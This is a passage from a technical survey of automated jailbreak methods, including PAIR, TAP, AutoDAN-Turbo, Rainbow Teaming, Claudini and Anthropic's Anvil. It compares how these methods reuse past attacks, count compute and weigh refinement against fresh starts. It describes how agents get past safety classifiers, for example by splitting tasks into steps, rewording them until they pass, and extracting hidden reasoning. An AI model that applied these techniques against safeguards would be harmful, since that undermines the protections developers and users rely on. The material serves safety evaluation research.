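When PAIR or TAP finishes with a request, the program discards the history of what worked, and the next request starts from the same instructions. A tester with several hundred requests may therefore make the same discovery many times. One remedy is to train the attacker model on its successes, as with OpenAI's GPT-Red. Another is to leave the model unchanged and keep the knowledge in an external store. The program then copies relevant parts of the store into the attacker model's instructions. The store can hold descriptions of strategies, finished prompts, success statistics or code.

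### Strategies extracted from past attempts

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) stores written descriptions of attack strategies in a library. In a warm-up stage, the attacker model attempts each practice request a fixed number of times, and a scorer model rates every reply. The program then repeatedly picks two attempts on the same request at random. If one scored higher, another language model, the summarizer, compares the two and describes the strategy behind the improvement. The program adds this description to the library unless it is already there.

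Both attempts concern the same request, so a difference in score can't come from one request being easier than another. It can still come from chance, because targets and scorers both behave somewhat randomly. Two equally good prompts will often get different scores, and the summarizer will then describe an improvement that doesn't exist. The warm-up procedure sets no minimum gap between the scores, so even a one-point difference can produce a library entry.

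On a new request, the program searches earlier attacks for replies similar to the target's latest one and gives the attacker model the strategies that led to improvements after those replies. This suits a target whose refusals vary with the reason for refusing. If the target sends the same stock refusal every time, the lookup can't distinguish one situation from another, and the attacker model will tend to get the same few strategies whatever the request.

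The warm-up can be expensive. With N practice requests and T attempts on each, it takes N × T target calls, because the procedure doesn't stop early when an attempt succeeds. If the warm-up takes W target calls in total, and the attack later uses an average of c calls on each of R requests, the full cost per request is

c + W/R.

For example, 50 practice requests with 100 attempts each would take 5,000 target calls. This adds 100 calls per request for a test set of 50 requests, which is more than PAIR's budget of 90, but only one call per request for a set of 5,000. A strategy library can therefore be a poor choice for a small benchmark and an excellent one for a company that tests its models every week. A reported average that leaves out the practice calls hides this difference.

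### An archive of prompts

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) stores complete prompts in a grid. In its safety tests, one side of the grid lists risk categories, such as criminal planning, and the other lists attack styles. The method adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that looks for a good solution of every kind instead of a single best one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes the method, describes a cycle with these steps:

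1. The program picks a stored prompt, and separately picks the cell that the new prompt should fit.
2. The attacker model rewrites the stored prompt to match that cell's risk category and attack style.
3. The target replies to the new prompt.
4. A judge compares the new prompt's result with that of the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps the winner.

The archive is both the method's memory and its final output, so there is no separate warm-up, and reuse begins as soon as the grid contains a prompt worth rewriting. The method reuses prompts because one that works for one kind of harm may work for another after small changes, so progress in one cell can spread to the rest of the grid.

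The result is a varied collection of prompts that is useful for safety training but doesn't show whether a particular request can be jailbroken. *Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges that the method needs far more computation than simpler attacks such as PAIR and is less likely to find a prompt for one specific behaviour. So a success rate over grid cells measures something different from a success rate over HarmBench requests.

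The grid also guarantees variety only along the dimensions its designers chose. Its categories are fixed, so a new style of attack has no cell of its own, and prompts in different cells may exploit the same weakness. Keeping one prompt per cell limits a ten-by-ten grid to 100 prompts. *RainbowPlus* (2025) removes this limit by keeping every prompt that scores at least 0.6 and differs enough in wording from the others. It also writes 20 variations in each cycle.

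Keeping only the winning prompt in each cell also means that a prompt the judge overrates can keep out better ones. For a fair comparison with the original method, *RainbowPlus* includes a version that reports only the prompt with the median score in each cell. A single overrated prompt affects the median less than the maximum, but choosing the median also leaves out some of the strongest attacks.

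### Remembering which tools work

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) uses a toolset of attacks that it can expand over time. Its main problem is deciding which attack to use on each test case. One part of its memory stores past test cases along with the attacks chosen for them. Another keeps a running record of how often each attack succeeded, how many queries it took, and how many times the system ran it. A short-term record lists the attacks already tried on the current case. For a new case, the system looks up similar past cases and the strategies that succeeded on them. It also tracks which combinations of attacks have worked best.

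The statistics on calls per try matter because the attack with the highest success rate may not be the best choice. If tries are independent, an attack that uses c calls per try and succeeds with probability p takes c/p calls per success on average. An attack that uses 20 calls and succeeds 40% of the time takes 50 calls per success, while a one-call attack that succeeds 10% of the time takes 10.

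The number of past runs is just as important, because a few unlucky runs can make a good attack look useless. An attack with a true success rate of 30% fails three times in a row about 34% of the time. A system that picked attacks purely by past success would then stop using it and never correct the error. If the system also records the number of runs, it can distinguish three failures from three hundred and retry attacks that have little data.

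*AutoRedTeamer* can also start with records from earlier red-teaming sessions. This reduces the number of calls in the new session, but counting queries per attack leaves out the calls made in the earlier sessions.

*JailbreakSkill* (August 2026) stores procedures as "skills", a format coding agents use for written instructions, sometimes with code and other resources. Separate skills cover rewriting a prompt, diagnosing a failure and improving the library itself. When a new way of rewriting passes validation, the system adds it to the shared library for later attacks. Because skills are separate, a developer can replace a weak diagnosis procedure without changing the rewriting ones, and can test what each contributes. Validation should keep out strategies that succeeded once by luck, but it also uses target calls, so a full count of those calls would include the ones used on candidates that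 failed validation.

*RedEvoAgent* (2026), published in the same month, puts its accumulated advice in one document, which is included in the attacker model's instructions. At each step, the attacker model either applies one of seven tools to the current prompt or sends the prompt to the target. Each action uses one turn, but the number of turns is a poor measure of computation because the tools range from a simple role-play rewrite to the token search of Zou and colleagues, which takes far more computation.

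### How much a stored library adds

The most direct way to test whether a memory helps is to run the same attacker with the same budget and an empty store. When Reddy and colleagues removed AutoAdv's stored techniques, for example, its success rate fell by six percentage points. The choice of requests can affect the result. The full AdvBench set contains near-duplicates, so a stored solution to one request will solve several others almost unchanged. Testing whether strategies carry over to new problems requires a set without these near-duplicates.

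The clearest measurement of a supplied library's effect comes from *Claudini* (2026), in which coding agents wrote attack algorithms instead of prompts. The algorithms required access to the target's weights. In each cycle, an agent read the existing methods and their results, programmed a new variant, ran it within a fixed computing budget, and used the outcome to plan the next one. Each new method was added to the pool for later cycles.

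The researchers ran each of two agents with and without the library to measure its effect. The library gave an agent 33 published methods and their results to start from. Without it, an agent started with only Zou and colleagues' token search, though it could still use the internet. The task was to make a small open model produce random text, and a lower loss means the model was more likely to produce that text.

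| Agent's model | Best loss with one earlier method | Best loss with 33 earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

Both agents did much better with the library, but for partly different reasons. They started from the strongest published method when they had the library and from a much older one when they didn't. Automated tuning of 25 published methods, with 100 trials each, had already reached a loss of 1.41 on the same model. GPT-5.5's result of 1.06 is only a little better, so most of its improvement may come from the better starting point. Opus 4.6 got far below 1.41 with the library, so it evidently improved on the methods it was given, but it didn't reach 1.41 without them.

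The history of the new methods supports this reading. *Claudini* traces most of the progress to recombining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings, and describes new ideas as rare. Its researchers suspect their setup is partly responsible, because an agent had to run a whole attack before learning anything about an idea. Without the library, Opus 4.6 searched the internet and found a relevant earlier method, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the method it already had. The comparison appears to rest on a single run for each agent and condition, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

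The agents' methods did carry over to new requests. In a separate test, the agents developed methods on a single harmful request, then used them on 40 other requests to attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety filter from OpenAI. The best new method succeeded on 80% of the 40 requests, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. This gap somewhat overstates the new methods' advantage, because the researchers picked the most successful of about 100 new methods using the same 40 requests, and had only 33 published methods to pick from.

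Excluding the computation needed to run the coding agent, the entire search for a better method took about a third of the computation allowed for one final attack. The 100 development experiments used a budget of 10^15 arithmetic operations each, or 10^17 in total, while each final attack could use 3 × 10^17.

### Anvil and the comparison with human testers

An autonomous agent can also plan the search itself, choosing when to change strategy, split a task or start again. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company met this goal in October. It compared the system with human participants on eight questions from its bounties on biological weapons, using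 three generations of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

These 24 results aren't independent, because they come from only eight questions and an approach that works on a question with one classifier may well work with another. The human results were also modest, so the baseline was low on some questions. In one bounty, more than seven weeks and 430 hours of work produced a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the technical post that Anthropic published in November.

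Anvil, the system described in the post, runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, each of which adapts its requests to the target's replies. Researchers can give it starting strategies so it doesn't have to discover every strategy itself.

A separate test concerned leaks of a model's hidden reasoning, which Anthropic's safeguards are supposed to keep private. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, and human experts found theirs after about 102,200. 智东西 also reports that the experts needed more than 27 hours to find a first leak. If both figures describe the same discovery, the experts were sending about one request per second and must have been using scripts. In that case, the test compared an AI agent with experts using their own automation, not with people typing prompts by hand.

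The ratio of 235 is also imprecise, because it is based on only one first success from each side. If each side had a constant small chance of producing a leak per request, the 90% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 12 to about 4,500. Even a ratio of 12 would be a large advantage. Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak, and this is stronger evidence than the ratio. The worst leaks the two sides found were about equally severe.

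Anvil got each of four protected model endpoints to complete six cybersecurity tasks, and its first success took between half an hour and 3.5 hours. Outside experts attempted 22 of the 24 combinations and reported success on 11. Anthropic rejected nine of those because the experts had used a less protected model to write or run part of the attack code. Excluding them makes sense for testing one model's safeguards, but real attackers can use other models too, so the two remaining successes understate what the experts could do.

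### Iteration, skill and access

These comparisons show that the whole system works well, but not how much of its success comes from refinement. Anvil differs from human testers in at least three ways at once: it can revise its requests very quickly, it uses a highly capable model, and it has unusual access.

Anthropic found that Anvil generally succeeded more often when it used a stronger Claude model, which fits the capability trend that Panfilov and colleagues measured with PAIR.

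Anvil's performance also depends on access. When Anthropic left the attacker model's own safeguards on, they blocked 97% of red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An outsider can't switch those safeguards off and would probably have to use a weaker open model. Anvil also has tools for probing the classifier's scores. If the human testers saw only whether a request got through, part of Anvil's advantage came from better feedback.

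Anthropic's comparison with its own earlier system is closer to a controlled test. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and the older system completed 75. The older system could already roll back a conversation, but it lacked the tools for probing scores and exploring complex strategies. The 35-percentage-point difference suggests that the added tools help, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the strategic planning. Comparing Anvil with a version that has the same model and budget but receives no replies or scores would isolate the effect of feedback.

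Anvil's records suggest that much of its work is fairly simple repetition. It often splits a task into steps, then rewords or translates one step until the classifier lets it through before moving on to the next. More than 84% of its sessions included at least five such attempts in a row. An agent that keeps its partial progress can do far better than one that starts over, even if it learns nothing from its failures except where to resume. If a task has k steps and each request gets through with probability q, an agent that retries each step separately needs k/q requests on average. With five steps and q = 0.2, that is 25 requests, compared with about 3,900 for an agent that has to start over after every failure.

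The number of messages also needs a baseline, because a complex hacking task takes many messages even without safeguards. Most tasks took Anvil 100 to 1,000 messages with the target's safeguards off and 1,000 to 10,000 with them on. The safeguards multiplied the number of messages by up to 28, and that multiple measures their strength better than the raw count does.

Human testers still found a wider range of attacks. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the biosecurity attempts by people and Anvil into 54 kinds of strategy. Both used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. Anvil scored higher on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and the six that only it used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. A developer who replaced the bounty with Anvil would get stronger attacks but could miss a third of the known strategies.

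### Reusing attacks to measure a defence

Anthropic also built a library of 79 sessions for testing new versions of the classifier that guards against reasoning leaks. Each session pairs a task with a strategy that had worked before. Starting from this library cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours, and the classifier versions still ranked in the same order.

A library like this can be used in two ways. A tester can replay the old requests exactly, or let the agent adapt them to the new defence. The two gave very different impressions of how much the classifier had improved:

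| Measure | Target | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that got past the classifier | – | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests needed for half of Anvil's sessions to succeed | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests needed for half of Anvil's sessions to succeed | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

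The new classifier cut the failure rate on fixed attacks by a factor of almost 80. Against Anvil, it raised the cost of an attack by a factor of three to three and a half, and half the sessions still eventually succeeded. A tester who ran only the fixed attacks might therefore conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Results on real traffic also improved, but Anthropic made other changes in the same period and doesn't attribute the whole improvement to Anvil.

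Stored attacks therefore lose their value as exact prompts much faster than as starting points. The gap shows that a test needs new prompts for each defence, but not that the agent has to learn from failed prompts, since fresh ones written from the same strategies might also have got past the defence.

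## Comparing methods at equal cost

Anthropic counted requests for Anvil, *Claudini* counted arithmetic operations, and most tests of PAIR and TAP count target calls. A method can use few of one of these units and many of another. Its ranking can also change with the size of the budget, even when the unit is the same.

### Unequal tries and uncounted work

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, in which a method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and the token search of Zou and colleagues on 31%. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings. It drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, and each request was judged by the best of these 392 replies. The token search ran for 500 steps but got only one reply, at the end. With a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least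 one success in 392 tries is 98%. They suggest that a fairer test would also have tried 392 of the strings that the token search produced along the way.

Changing the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, a fixed story template, with an attack that rewrites the request. The template got one reply per request and succeeded on 32% of them, while rewriting used five streams of up to five rounds and succeeded on 64%. They then allowed each attack at most five replies per request. The template rose to 66%, and rewriting, now limited to a single stream, fell to 16%. The number of streams and the number of replies changed together, so it's unclear which change hurt rewriting more. The two attacks still didn't use equal compute, since rewriting needs extra model calls to write prompts and check for refusals.

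Attacks tested with the same judge and test set can still have different budgets. For *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rebuild 30 published attacks, then ran them all on AdvBench with the same judge. Each attack kept the settings from its own paper, so a high score could still come from a large budget. Even with matching settings, the rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. A gap of that size between two papers may come from details of the code.

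A count of target calls doesn't include attacker calls, judge calls or prompt length. One attack tested by Nguyen and colleagues puts twenty worked examples before the request, and this still counts as a single call. Hand-written templates take almost no resources to send, but someone had to invent them, and papers rarely report how many drafts failed. The worked examples in PAIR's instructions also took human work that isn't counted.

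### Why the success curves cross

Suppose that tries are independent and that request i succeeds with probability p_i on each try. The expected success rate over n requests is then

ASR@B = 1 − [(1 − p_1)^B + … + (1 − p_n)^B] / n.

How much an attack gains from repeated tries depends on how its chances of success are spread across requests, as well as on their average. An attack that always works on 60% of requests and never on the rest has a 60% success rate however many tries it gets. An attack with a 20% chance on every request has a success rate of 20% after one try, 67% after five and 89% after ten.

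Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings of two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the success rate over 49 tries climbed as the temperature rose. Many requests had become less likely to succeed, while others had gone from almost no chance to a small one. With repeated tries, the second change raises the overall success rate far more than the first lowers it.

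*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this spread to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries from 100 tries per request, with an average error of 1.25 points, compared with 12.04 for a naive forecast. It also finds that attacks differ in how their chances of success are spread, so their success rates grow at different speeds. A refinement loop complicates this further because its chance of success can change from round to round. Reporting the whole curve of success rate against budget avoids choosing a single budget that may favour one method.

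### Counting computation

Computation offers a way to put all the models in an attack on one scale. The usual measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model with N parameters needs about 2NL of them to process L tokens. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use this rule to price each try. With T for the target, J for the judge and A for the attacker model, the costs are

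template attack: 2N_T L_T + 2N_J L_J

PAIR: 2N_T L_T + 2N_J L_J + 2N_A L_A.

The template attack picks one of eight prepared templates at random for every try and ignores the target's replies. PAIR runs as a single chain with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, which receives its last prompt, the reply and a yes-or-no verdict. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested both on 200 HarmBench requests with up to ten tries each. The table gives results for five of their nine targets, with computation in trillions of FLOPs:

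| Target | Templates: computation to reach 50% success | PAIR: computation to reach 50% success | Templates: success after 10 tries | PAIR: success after 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 40.9 | 79.9 | 67% | 75% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8 | 38.9 | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | 86% | 98% |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 24.5 | 44.8 | 83% | 75% |

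Templates needed less compute than PAIR to succeed on half of the requests, on all nine targets. On three of them, PAIR had the higher success rate after ten tries, so a tester who wants to find as many failures as possible might still prefer it there. The token search needed far more compute than either. On the first Tulu model in the table, it took 521 trillion FLOPs to reach 50%, over six times as many as PAIR.

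An 8-billion-parameter judge would use about 32 trillion FLOPs to read a single reply, based on the published formula and average text lengths. For most targets, that is more than the total compute reported for reaching 50% with templates, so either the lengths or the totals must be wrong. The judge's share of the compute is therefore uncertain.

The measure also makes large targets look harder to attack, because it includes the target's own computation. The token search needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion-parameter version. But each pass through the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation, so much of the increase would appear even if the larger model were no harder to attack. Templates needed only 2.8 times as much computation, and their final success rate fell only slightly,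 from 99% to 94%.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measure progress in FLOPs. They compared four types of attack: optimisation, self-refinement through prompting, selection from samples, and genetic search. For each one, they fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. A simple version is

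S(C) = a(1 − e^(−bC)),

where C is the computation spent, a is the ceiling, and b controls how quickly the attack approaches it. Prompting methods tended to be the most efficient. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared updates made from the same state, and found that prompt-based updates improved the prompt more effectively. Success also depended on the request, with misinformation typically easier to obtain than other harms.

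An earlier comparison reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on ten open models and counted the FLOPs each attack used. A random search over added tokens, called PRS, succeeded 89% of the time on average, compared with 28% for the token search of Zou and colleagues and 13% for PAIR. When a filter rejected improbable text and the attacks adapted to it, the average fell to 82% for PRS and 24% for the token search, and stayed at 13% for PAIR. PRS had the best combination of success and computation.

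The choice of attacks largely explains the conflict. PRS and the token search are both optimisation methods, but their success rates differed by 61 points, so a study's conclusion about optimisation depends on which one it includes. PRS also places the request inside a ready-made template, and the FLOP count excludes the work of developing that template. Boreiko and colleagues also gave every target a protective system prompt, which may have hurt PAIR more than PRS.

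Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs because they don't depend on the hardware and are easy to convert into energy or money. He and colleagues object that attacks with equal FLOPs can differ greatly in how much they expose themselves to the target. A developer who runs every model in-house can reasonably count FLOPs, while an outsider testing a closed model has more reason to count target calls.

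### Eleven attacks with 100 target calls each

He et al. gave 11 attacks the same budget of 100 calls to the target model per request. CodeAttack, CipherChat and DeepInception use fixed sets of hand-written templates. Best-of-N sampling makes random changes to the prompt. The other seven use an attacker model to write the prompts: PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN-Turbo, Rainbow Teaming, ReNeLLM, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer.

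The attacker model was Qwen2.5 7B, and Llama Guard 4 was the judge. The five targets ran at temperature zero. The replies that AutoDAN-Turbo collects during its warm-up counted towards its budget. These are the success rates of seven of the attacks on 200 HarmBench requests:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
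| CodeAttack | 95.5% | 96.0% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 94.5% | 58.0% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 65.9% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0% | 89.5% | 38.5% | 16.0% | 72.5% | 61.7% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 74.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% |

CodeAttack has only eight templates, so it used less than a tenth of the budget, yet it reached 90.7%. CipherChat reached 88.5% with five templates. The other three attacks did much worse, at 43.7% for GPTFuzzer, 27.7% for AutoDAN and 24.1% for DeepInception. Hand-written templates can therefore be very strong or very weak. Rainbow Teaming's score of zero may come from a failed run, because the same attacker reached 47% on the same target with JailbreakBench requests.

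Best-of-N's 11-point lead over TAP comes entirely from the two gpt-oss models, which are open models from OpenAI. On the other three targets, TAP averages 90% and best-of-N 81%. He and colleagues suggest that very uniform refusals from gpt-oss may have limited AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy lookup. Such refusals would also hinder PAIR and TAP, but not best-of-N. Alternatively, gpt-oss might be bad at handling scrambled text, and the test can't show which explanation is right.

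The ranking also changes with the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP leads best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% at 5 calls and trails it by 91.5% to 96.0% at 100. The same thing happens in the averages over all five targets on JailbreakBench:

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
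| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 47.8% | 54.4% |

TAP's early lead on Llama 3.1 8B is well outside sampling error, but its later deficit is nine requests out of 200. Variation between runs could matter as much as sampling error. He and colleagues print the HarmBench results for best-of-N twice, once beside each of two attacker models, although the method doesn't use an attacker. The averages are 81.3% and 78.4%, and the figures for gpt-oss 20B differ by 6.5 points. If these are separate runs, small gaps between methods are very weak evidence that one is better. The paper's confidence intervals account for the choice of requests but not for variation between runs.

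PAIR's result is a poor guide to its performance when used as designed, because He and colleagues ran one chain of up to 100 rounds instead of many short streams. The chain gained 29 points between the first and fifth calls, but only 18 between the tenth and the hundredth. Short streams would have let PAIR start afresh about 30 times in the same number of calls. PAIR's low first-call figure is also odd, since TAP reached 16.4% on its first call with the same attacker model.

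The small attacker model probably limits PAIR and TAP too. Replacing Qwen with Mistral 7B raised PAIR's HarmBench average from 60.8% to 65.4% and TAP's from 70.3% to 73.0%. Because the two models are similar in size, this robustness test doesn't show how the methods would perform with a much stronger attacker. Panfilov and colleagues found that success rises with the attacker's capability, so a stronger attacker should help PAIR and TAP, but it wouldn't help best-of-N. The test also leaves out multi-turn attacks, whose rankings can also change with the budget.

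### Paying for attacker calls

ReNeLLM rewrites the request and combines it with prepared templates. It averages only 3.9 target calls on HarmBench, but that count excludes the work done before each prompt is sent. A safety filter first checks whether the prompt still looks harmful, and if it doesn't, the attacker model has to rewrite it, up to ten times.

He and colleagues therefore recorded attacker calls separately. For Llama 3.1 8B and JailbreakBench, they found the smallest target-call budget at which each method reached a given success rate, and the average number of attacker calls per request at that budget:

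| Attack | Target-call budget for 60% success | Attacker calls | Target-call budget for 90% success | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.2 | not reached | – |

At 60% success, TAP is cheaper than AutoDAN-Turbo because it needs fewer target calls and fewer attacker calls. The ranking of ReNeLLM and PAIR depends on the relative cost of the two kinds of call. If an attacker call costs r times as much as a target call, and PAIR makes one target call for each attacker call, the average cost per request, measured in target calls, is 1 + 17.5r for ReNeLLM and 7.1 + 7.1r for PAIR. The two are equal when r is about 0.6. With a 7B attacker and an 8B target, r is likely to be close to 1, which makes PAIR cheaper. With a large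 commercial target, r could be far below 0.6, which would make ReNeLLM much cheaper. The ReNeLLM estimate excludes the cost of its safety filter.

### Newer closed models at 20 calls

In a second test, He and colleagues used 100 JailbreakBench requests and a limit of 20 target calls. They kept the two gpt-oss models and added three closed models from 2025 and early 2026. GPT-4o replaced Llama Guard 4 as the judge, and only its highest harmfulness grade counted as a success. ReCode is their own method, which they designed after the first test.

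| Attack | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCode | 96% | 98% | 85% | 80% | 46% | 81.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 96% | 83% | 31% | 54% | 21% | 57.0% |
| CodeAttack | 86% | 76% | 33% | 11% | 11% | 43.4% |
| TAP | 60% | 31% | 50% | 12% | 43% | 39.2% |
| Best-of-N | 33% | 36% | 7% | 2% | 12% | 18.0% |

TAP beat best-of-N by 50% to 7% on GPT-5 and by 43% to 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The small budget favours TAP, since best-of-N needed 30 calls to draw level in the first test. But TAP's average lead in that test was only seven points at 10 calls, so the budget alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 43 and 31 points. Best-of-N also fell further behind between 10 and 20 calls, as its average on the three closed models rose from 4.3% to 7.0% while TAP's rose from 20.3% to 35.0%.

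The change of judge may account for part of the difference. With the same attacker model and benchmark, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests to gpt-oss 20B within 20 calls in this test, but on only 56% within 100 calls in the first. More calls can't lower the success rate within a run, so the gap must come from the judge or from variation between runs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that correcting for false positives hurt best-of-N most, and a stricter judge could have the same effect. But TAP also led by 30 points on GPT-4o in the first test, with Llama Guard 4 as the judge and all 100 calls used. Random changes may work less well on these closed models than on the open ones.

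CodeAttack succeeded on at least 82% of requests to every target in the first test, but on only 11% of requests to Gemini and Claude. Old templates from published papers may therefore be a low-effort way to test an older model, yet reveal little about a newer one.

### Removing an inner rewrite-and-retry step

He and colleagues also tested whether ReCode would benefit from ReNeLLM's safety filter. The filter required the attacker model to rewrite any prompt that no longer looked harmful before the program could send it to the target. Removing the filter raised the average success rate from 77.6% to 81.0% and cut attacker calls per request from 19.0 to 7.0.

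The saving is large and appears on all five targets, but the gain in success is less certain. It is 2 to 6 points per target, or 17 requests out of 500 overall, which is within ordinary sampling error. The results suggest that the extra rewriting didn't help, but they don't establish that it did harm. It also didn't protect the quality of the answers. On the three closed models, the average harmfulness score was 0.63 with the filter and 0.66 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

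This result is compatible with the evidence for TAP's off-topic check, which tests whether a prompt still makes the original request. ReNeLLM's filter instead tests whether the prompt looks harmful. A well-disguised prompt can make the original request without looking harmful, so ReNeLLM's filter may reject the prompts most likely to get past the target.

ReCode doesn't use the target's replies. For each try, the attacker model writes a new version of the original request, using one attacker call per target call. ReCode succeeded about twice as often as TAP with a seventh of the attacker calls, but it also relies on prepared templates that TAP lacks, so the result doesn't show that feedback is useless. To isolate the effect of feedback, a tester would have to give both methods the same attacker instructions and templates and let only one of them read the replies.

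## Refining a failed prompt or starting afresh

The simplest way to withhold feedback from an attacker model is to have it start again after a failure. It then writes another first-round prompt with no record of its earlier attempts, whereas the version that refines its prompts receives the full record.

### Three baselines

In the pseudocode that Chao and colleagues give for a single stream of PAIR, the attacker model draws each prompt from a distribution q_A(C), where C is the record of earlier attempts, and the target draws its reply from q_T(P). The record is empty in the first round. After a failure, a tester can spend the next target call in four ways:

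| Method | Next prompt | What can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Resend | The same P | Randomness in the target |
| Perturb | P with new random changes | Randomness in the target, plus small changes to the text |
| Start afresh | A new draw from q_A(empty) | Randomness in the target and the attacker model |
| Refine | A draw from q_A(C) | Randomness in both models, plus the record of failures |

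Refinement and fresh starts differ only in the record C, so comparing them isolates the effect of feedback. The other two baselines are easier to beat for reasons unrelated to feedback. A loop may do better than resending because ten different prompts are better than one prompt sent ten times, and better than random changes because a language model writes more persuasive prompts than a program that scrambles letters. For example, TAP's early lead over best-of-N sampling in the tests by He and colleagues could come from the quality of its first prompts.

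Whether refinement appears to work can depend on the baseline. Hughes and colleagues found that trying 500 random variations of each request succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for resending the request unchanged. A refinement loop that reached 30% with the same number of calls would do far better than resending but much worse than random variation. It is also unclear what resending measures, since Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether its extra successes come from the model randomly failing to refuse or from incoherent replies that happen to satisfy the judge.

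### Why later rounds succeed less often

A tester can estimate the fresh-start baseline from first-round results alone, using the formula 1 − (1 − p)^T, where p is the probability that a single try succeeds and T is the number of tries. But each request needs its own p, and an average can be badly misleading. Suppose the attacker model never learns or changes, and half of the requests succeed with probability 0.5 per try and the other half with probability 0.02.

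| Try | Success rate on requests still unsolved | Requests solved so far | Prediction from the average p of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 18% | 39% | 45% |
| 3 | 12% | 47% | 59% |
| 4 | 8% | 51% | 70% |
| 5 | 5% | 53% | 78% |

The success rate per try falls from 26% to 5% because the easy requests drop out, leaving mostly hard ones. Predicting from the average assumes that the remaining requests are as easy as the original set, so the prediction is 25 percentage points too high after five tries. A refinement loop that solved 65% of these requests in five rounds would be well above the true baseline of 53%, but a tester who used the average would conclude that feedback had made the attack worse.

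The falling rate can also mislead. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that TAP's first step accounted for 247 of its 477 successes on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1, slightly more than half in both cases. The study concludes that deeper iteration brings diminishing returns. As with PAIR's early successes, this is weak evidence about feedback, because in the example above, which involves no refinement, the first of five tries accounts for 49% of the successes.

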